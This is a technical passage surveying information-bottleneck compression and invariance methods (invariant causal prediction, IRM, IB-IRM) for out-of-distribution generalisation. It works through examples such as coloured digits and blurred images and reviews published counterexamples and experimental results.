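None of this guarantees that a trained network is minimal. Achille and Soatto propose several ways it could become so. If each layer computes its output only from the layer before, a later layer can't carry more information about a nuisance than an earlier one. So the last layer, if it is still sufficient, is at least as insensitive to the nuisance as the rest. Noise or pooling between layers further lowers the bound on this information, because the next layer receives fewer bits. But sufficiency becomes harder to achieve as a network grows, and when connections skip layers, a layer no longer depends only on the one before it, though this dependence still holds between larger blocks.

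They also consider noise in the network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training. With more noise, the weights can store fewer bits about the training data. They prove that, for one layer and under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, this also limits how many bits the layer's output carries about a new input. They argue that ordinary training has a similar effect, because it favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The bound can be loose for several layers.

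In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 40 attributes of faces, and a second network redrew each face from the first one's representation. With heavier compression, the redrawn faces kept their facial features, but their backgrounds and hairstyles became more random. The change in backgrounds fits the theory, but several of the 40 attributes describe hair, so the compression may also have removed information the task needed.

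Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, had already tried a more direct method, multiplying each output of a layer by a random number with mean 1. The network computed the amount of noise separately for each input, and the loss penalised too little noise. A coefficient β set the size of the penalty, so a larger β meant more compression.

In one experiment, a handwritten digit covered part of each CIFAR-10 photograph. One network learned to classify the photographs, and a second tried to identify the digit from the first network's representation. As β, the weight on compression, increased, the second network made more errors, while the first classified the photographs more accurately. In another test, each image contained one digit to classify and 21 distracting objects. With a small β, information about the distractors reached the upper layers. With a larger β, the network discarded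 this information once a layer received input from enough of the image to recognise a distractor. Too much compression also removed information about the target, and in a separate test on CIFAR-10 the error rate rose sharply.

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, repeated the covered-photograph test with a simpler method, *label smoothing*, which changes the training labels, for example to 91 percent for the correct class and 1 percent for each of nine others. This made the digit covering each photograph much harder to read from the network's second-to-last layer, but did not noticeably improve classification of the photographs. So removing a nuisance does not always improve predictions, even on new images from the same source.

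### When invariance is complete

If X determines Y, the label itself is a minimal sufficient representation. Then I(Z;X) = I(X;Y) = H(Y), the bound is zero, and Z is independent of every nuisance, so the full claim of invariance is correct in this case.

Several papers build this case into their definitions. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) aims for a representation with I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) = I(Y;Z). Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, define a minimal representation by I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y), so Z depends on the input only through the target and is therefore independent of nuisances. But they derive the equation from the fact that I(Z;Y) is a lower bound on I(Z;X), and a sufficient representation can't always reach that bound. In the four-letter example, every sufficient representation has at least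 1 bit of information about X and exactly 0.397 bits about Y.

For a minimal sufficient representation, the bound equals H(S|Y), the uncertainty about the correct forecast S that remains once we know the target Y. It is zero exactly when the target determines the forecast, which can happen even when the input does not determine the target. For example, if the target is an animal's species, a photograph might show the animal's family but give no clue to its species within that family. Then S is just the family, which the species determines.

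*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* and Dubois and colleagues defend the assumption that inputs determine labels by noting that image datasets usually give each image a single label. But a new image can still be ambiguous, even if every image in the dataset has only one label. Kudo's proof that label smoothing compresses optimally needs the same assumption. On a version of CIFAR-10 where several people labelled each image, Kudo found representations with a better trade-off between compression and prediction.

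### A blurred photograph

Let Y and N be independent fair coin flips. If N is heads, the image is clear and shows Y. If N is tails, the image is blurred and shows nothing. The blur is a nuisance because it affects the image but is independent of Y.

The correct probability that Y = 1 is 0 or 1 for a clear image and 1/2 for a blurred one. The minimal sufficient representation therefore has three values, "0", "1" and "unknown", with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, which is the least information about the image that any sufficient encoder can keep. The image carries 0.5 bits about Y because it determines Y half the time, so the bound is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

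The representation attains it. "Unknown" appears exactly when the image is blurred, so the representation reveals N completely. Every other sufficient representation must do so too, because "unknown" can be computed from any of them. No sufficient representation can therefore be less sensitive to blur than the minimal one.

In general, a minimal encoder keeps any nuisance variation that changes how confident the prediction should be. The photographs partly covered by digits may contain such variation, since one digit can hide more of the picture than another. If so, even a perfect encoder would keep some information about the digit.

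How much information a minimal representation contains about a nuisance also depends on which nuisance it is, even if the joint distribution of X and Y is the same. The camera that is upside down one time in ten shows the wrong digit one time in ten. A display that is stuck on 6 a tenth of the time, stuck on 9 a tenth of the time, and otherwise correct shows the wrong digit equally often. In both cases the minimal representation is the visible digit.

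| Nuisance | Bits about X | Bits about Y | Bound on I(Z;N) | Actual I(Z;N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Upside-down camera | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Stuck display | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.2 |

The shortfall ε has its largest possible value, H(Y|X) = 0.469 bits, for the camera. It is 0 for the blur, even though X does not determine Y.

A small H(Y|X) does not make the minimal representation nearly invariant, although Achille and Soatto remark that ε is usually small enough to ignore because images leave little doubt about their labels. For example, X might take 1,024 equally likely values, with the probability that Y = 1 between 0.99 and 0.999 for half of them and between 0.001 and 0.01 for the other half. H(Y|X) is then at most 0.081 bits. But if all these probabilities differ, a minimal sufficient encoder has to distinguish all the inputs, which takes 10 bits.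 At most 1 of those bits can be about the target, so at least 9 are about the random seed in Achille and Soatto's construction.

Giving up exact sufficiency solves this problem. For any representation, steps 1 to 3 of the proof give I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). Merging the 1,024 inputs into two groups by their most likely label lowers this bound to less than 0.1 bits and barely affects prediction. In practice, a bottleneck that tolerates a small loss of information about Y can therefore be much more invariant than an exactly minimal sufficient encoder.

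Once we give up sufficiency, though, we can no longer tell from the number of bits which ones the encoder has kept. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, point out that encoders with the same I(Z;X) can divide it differently between the label and everything else. If an image consists of a label bit and an unrelated bit, copying either one gives I(Z;X) = 1. The bottleneck's reward for prediction favours the label bit, but a single coefficient controls both this reward and the penalty on the rest.

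One approach adds a separate penalty on I(Z;X|C), where C is the label or a group of labels. The gains were clearest in classification with little training data. The analysis assumes that the labels are reliable and that the relevant part of the image determines them. For the blurred photographs, I(Z;X|Y) is 1 bit in the minimal sufficient representation, and that bit records whether the label can be known from the photograph or only guessed. A strong penalty on I(Z;X|Y) would push the encoder to discard this information about uncertainty.

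### Posteriors as targets

The blurred photograph is another counterexample to the claim in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that a minimal sufficient code must be invariant to all nuisance variation. The paper is about whether groups of neurons represent a *posterior*, the probability distribution of a stimulus given the neurons' input. If the stimulus is the target, the posterior is S.

The claim is true if the target is the posterior itself, but this changes what counts as a nuisance. Because the input determines the posterior, a minimal code for the posterior is independent of everything that the posterior is independent of. Blur determines whether the posterior is certain or evenly split, so it is no longer a nuisance, and the code still reveals it.

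The same problem affects the paper's own examples. In two of its tasks, the input comes from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, and each neuron fires most for stimuli near its preferred value. A gain that varies from trial to trial scales each group's activity, much as contrast affects vision. The paper calls the gains nuisances, and they are independent of the stimulus. But a higher gain produces more spikes and therefore a narrower posterior, so a code that represents the posterior's width correctly must carry some information about the gains.

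The paper's test, the *functional information bottleneck*, does not depend on the claim. It trains two probes on a network's hidden layer, one to decode the posterior and one to reconstruct the network's input. If the layer's code is minimal and sufficient, the first probe should do well and the second should do poorly. For comparison, the paper uses a "copycat" network that passes its input through unchanged and a network built to encode only the posterior.

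In one task, networks estimated a stimulus from two groups of neurons that both respond to it. In another, they added two stimuli, each encoded by one group. In both tasks, the posterior was easy to decode from the trained networks, but the input was also about as easy to decode as it was from a network trained to copy it. The trained networks had rearranged the input without compressing it. Networks trained only on low gains did compress the input when tested on higher gains, but they lost information about the posterior's width along with the information they didn't need.

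In the third task, recurrent networks tracked a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. They discarded some of the input, especially older measurements, but less than an optimal filter would. The posterior was also harder to decode from these networks than from either comparison network. Reducing the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did not produce a minimal code.

All these networks were trained on squared error, for which the minimal representation is the posterior mean. Training therefore didn't reward them for representing the posterior's width, which may be why some of them lost it. This doesn't explain why the networks in the first two tasks kept more of their input than either the mean or the full posterior requires. Performing well did not make these networks minimal, so the bound guarantees little about their sensitivity to nuisances.

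### Where the proof needs independence

Step 3 of the proof requires N to be independent of Y. Otherwise, I(Z;Y|N) can be smaller than I(Z;Y), and the bound can fail. For an extreme example, suppose N is a copy of a fair binary label Y that X determines. The minimal representation Z = Y then carries 1 bit about N, but the formula gives a bound of 0. The proof therefore doesn't cover features correlated with the target, such as the hospital in an unbalanced pool of X-rays.

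## What stability across environments identifies, from 2016

Pooling data from several environments hides the changes that mark a feature as spurious. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of coloured digits in which a learner that ignores the environments relies on the spurious feature.

### Shape and colour

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives each handwritten digit in MNIST the label 0 if it is from 0 to 4 and 1 if it is from 5 to 9, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. It colours each digit red or green to match the resulting label, but deliberately uses the wrong colour for 20 percent of images in one training environment, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment.

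Let "shape" mean which of the two groups a digit belongs to. Shape agrees with the label 75 percent of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 85 percent of the time when the two training environments are pooled equally, and 10 percent of the time in the test environment.

The errors in shape and colour are independent, so we can multiply the odds when the labels are equally common. If both features point to label 1, the odds are (0.75/0.25) · (0.85/0.15) = 17 to 1, so the probability of label 1 is 0.94. If only colour points to 1, the probability is 0.65. If only shape does, it is 0.35, and if neither does, it is 0.06. All four probabilities differ, so the minimal sufficient representation of the pooled data keeps both shape and colour.

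Under zero-one loss, only the more likely label matters, and colour always determines it. The minimal representation is therefore colour alone, which gives 85 percent accuracy in training and 10 percent at test. Shape alone would give 75 percent in both.

More compression does not help, because in the pooled data colour carries 0.390 bits about the label and shape carries 0.189. An encoder with room for only one of them does better in training by keeping colour.

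Trained networks behave much like this. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by *empirical risk minimisation*, which is the ordinary practice of minimising average training loss, and it reached 87.4 percent accuracy in training but 17.1 percent at test. With grey images, the same method reached 73.5 percent in training and 73.0 percent at test.

### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) had already used the environment labels in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a statistics journal in 2016. Their method is called *invariant causal prediction*.

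The method assumes a causal model, in which a rule generates each variable from its *direct causes* and random noise. The *descendants* of Y are the variables that Y affects, directly or through other variables. An *intervention* changes the rule for some variable. If no intervention changes the rule for Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. We don't need to know which other rules changed.

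The procedure has two steps:

1. For every set of input variables, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all environments.
2. Report the variables that belong to every set that passes.

For linear models with normal noise, one version of the test fits a regression to all environments but one. It then checks whether the prediction errors in the remaining environment are larger than expected by chance.

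The guarantee holds because the set of direct causes passes a test at the 5 percent significance level with probability at least 0.95. Whenever it passes, every variable common to all passing sets is a direct cause. This is true for any collection of environments, but the passing sets may have no variable in common.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data on gene activity. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in experiments that disable other genes than in ordinary conditions, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes. The method would identify YPL273W as a cause if every other passing set also contained it.

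Suppose we give the method the shape and colour of the coloured digits as two ready-made variables. Colour fails because it agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other. Shape and colour together also fail. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty set, because the two labels are equally common in both environments. No variable belongs to every passing set, so the method returns no variables. It avoids wrongly selecting colour but also fails to identify shape.

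More informative environments can solve this problem. In the linear model with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify all the direct causes if, for each variable other than Y, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value different from its usual mean. Their counterexample shows what can happen when the value equals the mean. Let Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise, where X₃ equals −X₂ plus noise of its own, and X₂ and this noise have the same distribution with mean 0. Fixing either X₂ or X₃ at 0, its usual mean, leaves the distribution of X₂ + X₃ unchanged. Y then has the same distribution in these two environments as in the one where neither variable is fixed, so the empty set passes.

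Pooling two environments can only reduce the set of causes that the method can identify. With a single environment, the empty set always passes the invariance test, so the method identifies no causes. Pooling does provide larger samples, so Peters and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between identification and statistical power.

The method has practical limits too. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets to test. In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) adds that the tests can reject every set if the causal model is only approximately right. The method also needs variables that play causal roles, which individual pixels do not.

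### Learning an invariant representation

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, replaces the search over sets with a learned representation Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a Φ on which a single predictor w is optimal in every training environment. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every e.

For squared error and log loss, the constraint means that the average of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value of Φ(X) occurs. This is equivalent to Y ⊥ E | Z when Y is binary, but weaker for other targets. Suppose X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and Y is X₁ plus independent noise with the same variance. If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both, so X₁ satisfies the constraint. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the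 spread of Y around that average changes.

Let X₂ be Y plus noise with variance 1. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies mostly on X₂. An intervention that sets X₂ to a million would ruin the model's predictions.

The constraint is hard to impose, because checking a single Φ means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and minimises

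Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here w is a number that multiplies every prediction. If the slope is not zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose labels are coded as −1 and +1, and a predictor outputs +c or −c according to colour. Under squared error, the best c is 0.6 where colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time and 0.8 where it agrees 90 percent of the time. Setting c to 0.7 is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so both slopes are nonzero. For a predictor based on shape, the best c is 0.5 in both environments, so setting c to 0.5 gives zero penalty. Always predicting 0 also gives zero penalty, but its loss is higher.

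On the coloured digits, IRMv1 scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent at test, close to the 75 percent that a perfect shape predictor would reach. But this depended on careful tuning of λ, which a random search over 50 trials had set to about 91,257, according to *Fishr* (2021). *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that this search used accuracy in the test environment. So the result shows that the objective can lead to a good predictor, but not that someone without test data would find it.

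Arjovsky also gives a theorem on why two environments can be enough. It assumes that an unseen cause H determines a binary target except for random flips, that the target produces a binary effect, and that the input is an invertible function of H and the effect. The theorem states that for almost any two reliabilities of the effect, one for each environment, every invariant representation is a function of H alone, and the one with the lowest error recovers H exactly.

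The coloured digits show that both statements are too strong. Consider a representation that encodes only whether shape and colour agree. Given either value, the two labels are equally likely in every environment, so the representation is invariant even though it depends on colour. Recovering H exactly is also unnecessary when H is the digit, because knowing only the digit's group gives the same error as knowing the digit itself. The theorem works better as a statement about predictors. Kamath and colleagues show that when the labels are equally common, any two environments that differ in how reliably colour predicts the label leave only two invariant predictors, one based on shape and one that always outputs 0.

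### Counterexamples to IRM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how many environments IRM needs in general in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label is −1 or +1, and each feature is normally distributed around a mean whose sign depends on the label. The means and variances of invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of environmental features vary. If the input is a linear mixture of the features and the representation is also linear, IRM has the right solution only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

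For example, suppose two environmental features have independent noise with variance 1. For label +1, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments. A representation that includes this sum satisfies the constraint and predicts better than the invariant features alone. In a third environment, where the means are −2 and −1, the sum usually predicts the wrong label. Training on three environments would usually expose the problem, but an image may have thousands of environmental features.

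For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed an encoder that outputs only the invariant features for inputs near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. When there are many environmental features, almost all training data are near the training environments, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough away, the encoder leads to the same predictions as ordinary training. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough there, those predictions can be wrong more than 97 percent of the time. This proves that the objective permits such an encoder, though not that training would find it.

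Kamath and colleagues found a problem that remains even with unlimited data and many environments. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, while colour agrees 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other and 10 percent at test. The table gives each predictor's output when shape points to +1, and its loss (half the squared error).

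| Predictor | Output, colour agrees with shape | Output, colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, zero slopes only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor in the third row has zero slope in both training environments, yet it relies on colour more than the predictor from ordinary training does. It is too confident when shape and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree. These errors cancel in the slope, which measures only whether scaling every output would help. Adding more training environments does not remove this solution, and IRM still favours it if colour is wrong less than 28 percent of the time in each of them.

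Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these error rates. IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, although the calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse. For both methods, the network that performed best on the training environments did only about as well at test as always answering 0. In the original coloured-digit task, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training, but the network selected by its performance on the training environments did worse at test than always answering 0.

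Sampling error can also make exact IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where shape is wrong 25 percent of the time and exact IRM finds the shape predictor. To imitate a finite sample, they changed the error rates of shape to 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 percent, with similarly small changes for colour. Among predictors with zero slope in every environment, exact IRM could then select only the constant 0. A finite λ allows small differences, but they knew of no principled way to choose λ. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, in which ordinary training with modern networks and data augmentation did as well as the best specialised methods.

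### Which sets are invariant

Even a perfect test of invariance would leave open which sets pass it. Patel answers this for sets of named variables in a causal model, using three assumptions:

- *Modularity*: no environment changes the rule that generates Y or the distribution of its noise.
- *Descendant activation*: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given the set differs between some two environments.
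- *Parent activation*: for every set that lacks a direct cause of Y, the distribution of Y given the set differs between some two environments.

Under these assumptions, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of Y and no descendant of Y. The set of direct causes is therefore the unique minimal invariant set, but other sets are usually invariant too.

Modularity alone is enough to prove that all these sets are invariant. Given its direct causes, Y is independent of every other variable that is not its descendant. Conditioning on such a variable as well as the direct causes therefore leaves the conditional distribution of Y unchanged, and modularity makes that distribution the same in every environment.

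The activation conditions exclude all other sets. Without descendant activation, an effect of Y can look stable across environments. For example, if colour had agreed with the label 85 percent of the time in both training environments, it would have passed the stability test but still failed to predict the label on the new images. An environment usually reveals a descendant's instability by changing a rule on the causal path from Y to that descendant.

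Without parent activation, a set that is too small can be invariant. The coloured digits lack parent activation, so the empty set is invariant for them. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the digits in the second environment are from 5 to 9. Label 1 then has probability 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.65 in that environment, compared with 0.5 in the first. The empty set is no longer invariant but shape still is, so shape becomes the unique minimal invariant set.

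Shifting the direct causes is not always enough, because the effects of the shifts on Y can cancel. The rule for Y may also level off at high values, so a large shift in one cause can push Y into the flat region, where the other causes no longer affect it.

Testing direct causes one at a time would also be a mistake, because invariance is a property of the whole set. If Y has two direct causes, the distribution of Y given only one of them usually changes when the other shifts.

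The activation conditions come close to assuming the theorem's second half, which makes that half less surprising. Patel acknowledges that they do not follow from simpler facts about the causal graph. They are still useful because they separate two ways a collection of environments can be uninformative. When both conditions hold, invariant causal prediction with error-free tests would return exactly the direct causes.

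### Checking the theorem, and false alarms

Patel tested the predictions on eight randomly generated causal models that satisfied the assumptions by design. Each model had eight input variables, three of which were direct causes of Y. The data came from five environments.

| Fraction of cases | 500 samples | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | At least 0.95 |
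| Sets missing some direct causes rejected | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Direct causes plus one non-descendant accepted | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Single descendants rejected | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Direct causes accepted and every smaller set rejected | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Approaches 1 |

The last row is lower because one wrong decision among dozens of tests is enough for failure.

The third row gives only weak support to the claim that invariant sets are not unique. In a separate study with 2,000 samples, the same kind of test detected a descendant added to the direct causes only 28 percent of the time, so it accepts most such sets even when they are not invariant. The fourth row tests descendants without the direct causes, so parent activation would be enough to explain their rejection. The experiment doesn't test a set with all the direct causes and a descendant, which is the case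 where descendant activation is needed most.

The separate study measured how often different tests wrongly reject the direct causes (their *Type I error*), where the intended rate was 0.05. The columns cover three kinds of rule for Y.

| Test | Linear | Increasing curve | Levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare residuals among samples with similar predictions | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
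| Patel's choice | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 |

The test in the top row fits one regression to the pooled data and groups samples with similar predictions. Within each group, it compares the prediction errors, or residuals, between environments. Samples with similar predictions can still have very different inputs, so a flaw in the regression may affect one environment more than another and look like a change in Y.

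The *generalised covariance measure* also requires predicting the environment from the inputs. Strong interventions make the environment almost perfectly predictable, leaving few comparable inputs from different environments. Patel attributes the false alarms to this lack of overlap. But the error fell from 1.000 to 0.133 when Patel reduced the smoothing in the regressions by a factor of 10,000, so the smoothing seems to explain much of the error.

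Patel's chosen test uses a more flexible regression, groups samples by their inputs, and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see what differences chance would produce. As a result, it has low power to detect added descendants. A version without the grouping detected 86 percent of them, but its Type I error was 0.160 when the rule leveled off.

The guarantee of invariant causal prediction depends on the direct causes passing the invariance test. With a Type I error rate of 0.493, they fail it about half the time, and the reported variables may then include false causes.

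Patel also tried a harder problem, with 1,000 variables, four direct causes and a preliminary step that kept ten candidates. With 2,000 samples, choosing the smallest accepted set found exactly the right variables in 38 percent of runs and averaged 0.62 false causes per run. Taking the variables common to all accepted sets succeeded in 25 percent of runs, with no false causes. When the direct causes never shifted, this second rule returned almost nothing, as it should without parent activation. Linear invariant causal prediction also produced no false causes and was exactly right in half the runs, so the more general test had no advantage on this problem.

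### Two meanings of "smallest"

The smallest sufficient representation for pooled data has to keep all the information about Y, but an invariant representation need not. In the original coloured digits, both labels are equally common in every environment, so the smallest invariant representation is a constant that ignores the image.

| Representation | Bits kept of shape and colour | Bits about the label | Sufficient for the pool | Invariant | Test accuracy |
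|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 1.91 | 0.489 | yes | no | 10% |
| Colour | 1 | 0.390 | no | no | 10% |
| Shape | 1 | 0.189 | no | yes | 75% |
| Whether shape and colour agree | 0.91 | 0 | no | yes | 50% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | no | yes | 50% |

No representation of these images is both sufficient for the pool and invariant, because every sufficient one has to keep colour. To get shape, we have to first keep only the invariant representations, then choose those that predict best, and then take the smallest of them. IRM's objective covers the first two steps but has no term for size.

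Which invariant predictor is best can depend on the training environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. The average of Y given either input alone is 0.3 times that input in every environment, but the average given both inputs varies between environments. Each input therefore supports an invariant predictor, and no invariant predictor uses both. The predictor that uses X₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The predictor that uses X₂ has a slightly lower loss when X₂ is rarely 0, but its loss rises towards 0.50, the loss for always predicting 0, as X₂ becomes almost always 0. If X₂ is rarely 0 in all the training environments, IRM chooses the X₂ predictor, which does worse than the X₁ predictor in environments where X₂ is often 0.

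This can't happen under Patel's assumptions. Every invariant set then contains the direct causes, and its other variables add nothing to the prediction, so all invariant sets, including the smallest, predict Y equally well.

We can then reconcile the two meanings of "smallest" by leaving out the descendants of Y before pooling. For the remaining variables, the minimal sufficient representation is the distribution of Y given its direct causes. Modularity makes this distribution the same in every environment, so the representation is invariant however we mix the data. The representation can be smaller than the set of direct causes, as when the digit's group replaces the digit. But we need to know which variables are descendants, and we generally can't determine that from a single pooled distribution.

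## Combining invariance with a compression penalty, from 2021

In 2021 two groups combined an invariance penalty like IRM's with the information bottleneck's compression penalty. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) began by examining when each penalty can help, which depends on how much the stable features reveal about the target.

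### Fully and partly informative features

Ahuja and colleagues use IRM's version of invariance, which requires only that the average of Y given the features be the same in every environment. Invariant features are *fully informative* if, in every environment, Y is independent of X given those features, so the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction. Otherwise they are *partly informative*.

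The two versions of the coloured digits dataset differ in how informative shape is about the label. In the original, some labels are deliberately wrong, and colour follows the label even then. Shape is only partly informative because colour helps to detect the wrong labels. In the second version, the target is the digit itself, from 0 to 9, and each digit has its own colour. Every image has the matching colour in one training environment, while in the other 90 percent do and the rest get a random colour. All the test colours are random. Shape is fully informative in this version because colour adds nothing once we know the digit.

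For a target with two values, this distinction largely determines whether minimality leads to invariance. If the invariant features are fully informative, P(Y | X) depends only on them and is the same in every environment, so pooling the environments in any proportions leaves it unchanged. The invariant features are then sufficient for the pool. The minimal sufficient representation is a function of them and is also invariant, and we can define it without environment labels.

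If the invariant features are only partly informative, they are generally not sufficient for the pool, so the minimal sufficient representation has to keep spurious features, as it does with colour in the original digits. The evenly mixed hospitals were an exception because the mark's effects cancelled.

Ahuja and colleagues expect most hand-labelled datasets to be of the fully informative kind, because people label a picture by looking at the object. An exception would be a picture in which the animal is blurred and the labeller identifies it from the background.

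### The two-bit example

Ordinary training can fail even when the invariant features are fully informative. Let A be a fair bit for an animal's shape, and let the target Y equal A. A second bit B, for the background, matches A with a probability p that varies between environments but is always above one half and below 1. A linear classifier answers 1 when

a·A + b·B ≥ (a + b)/2.

Suppose a is larger than |b|. If A = 1, the left side exceeds the right by (a + b)/2 or (a − b)/2, depending on B, and both are positive. If A = 0, the left side falls short by one of the same two amounts. Every such classifier is therefore right on all four combinations of bits. Its error is zero, the lowest possible, in every environment, so it also passes IRM's test under zero-one loss, no matter how many environments of this kind are added.

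The classifiers disagree only when B takes a new value. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. If A = 1 and B = −1, the weighted sum is 0.5, so the classifier wrongly outputs 0. Only a classifier with b = 0 is correct for every value of B.

An entropy constraint selects that classifier. With p = 0.9, the options are:

| Representation | Entropy | Lowest training error |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.469 bits | 0 |
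| Shape, A | 1 bit | 0 |
| Background, B | 1 bit | 10% |

The same applies to the weighted sum a·A + b·B. It takes four different values if b is not 0, with an entropy of 1.469 bits, and two values if b = 0, with an entropy of 1 bit. The zero-error classifier with the lowest entropy therefore ignores the background.

The uniqueness theorem for minimal sufficient representations does not determine this choice, because all the classifiers with a > |b| give the same answers on every input that occurs in training, and representations that differ only on events of probability zero count as the same. The constraint works because the sum is linear, so any weight on B already produces extra values in training. A nonlinear encoder could output A whenever B is 0 or 1 and use B only for other values, and its training entropy would also be 1 bit. The example also requires B to be wrong occasionally,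 because if p were 1 in every training environment, A and B would be equally good.

### The theorems

The general model for classification replaces the two bits with lists of numbers. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features lie on, and noise flips the label with a fixed probability q below one half. The input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. The goal is an error rate of q in every environment, including unseen ones.

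The *support* of a feature is the set of values it can take. *Support overlap* means that every value possible in a new environment was also possible in some training environment, though perhaps with a different probability.

The first result is that classification requires support overlap for the invariant features. Suppose these features are bounded in training and there is a gap between the two classes. We can then tilt the boundary slightly within the gap without changing any training label, so no algorithm can tell which boundary is the true one. As a result, for every deterministic algorithm there is an environment, with invariant features between the two boundaries, where its error exceeds q. Linear regression doesn't need this overlap, because an algorithm can learn the slope of the relation from numerical targets and use a linear rule to extend it to new values.

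Ahuja and colleagues add an entropy penalty to ordinary training (IB-ERM) and to IRM (IB-IRM). The table shows which methods have a guarantee.

| Task | Invariant features | New invariant values at test | New spurious values at test | Ordinary training | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full or partial | yes | yes or no | no | no | no | no |
| Classification | Full | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
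| Classification | Full | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Classification | Partial | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Classification | Partial | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Regression | Full | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Regression | Partial | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The guarantee in the second row also requires every combination of invariant and spurious values to be possible in training, and classifiers may then use spurious features without harm. In the last row, IRM and IB-IRM also need more than twice as many training environments as the input has dimensions, and the environments must differ in a sufficiently general way.

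The third row contains the main new result. It assumes that in training the spurious features equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. When q = 0, a linear score that puts weight on the spurious features contains some of this noise. A perfect classifier's score has the correct sign whatever the noise is, so its average over the noise also has the correct sign. That average depends only on the invariant features and has lower entropy, because removing independent noise lowers entropy. The lowest-entropy solution therefore puts no weight on the spurious features.

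Compression alone fails when the invariant features are partly informative. In one example, the label is 1 if two fair bits differ and 0 if they match, except for random errors, and a spurious bit copies the label with fewer errors. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the two invariant bits have more entropy than the spurious bit, so a bottleneck would lead the encoder to keep the spurious one. An encoder could remove this difference in entropy by storing only whether the two bits differ, which takes 1 bit, but the spurious bit would still predict the label better in training. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) makes a similar point about the coloured digits, where colour has less entropy than shape.

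Some problems need both the invariance constraint and the compression penalty. Suppose the label is a noisy copy of an invariant bit, one spurious bit is a noisy copy of the invariant bit, and another is a noisy copy of the label. The first spurious bit adds no information about the label once we know the invariant bit, so it satisfies the invariance constraint and only the compression penalty removes it. The second does add information about the label, but its reliability varies between environments, so the invariance constraint excludes it.

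### Numbers from the experiments

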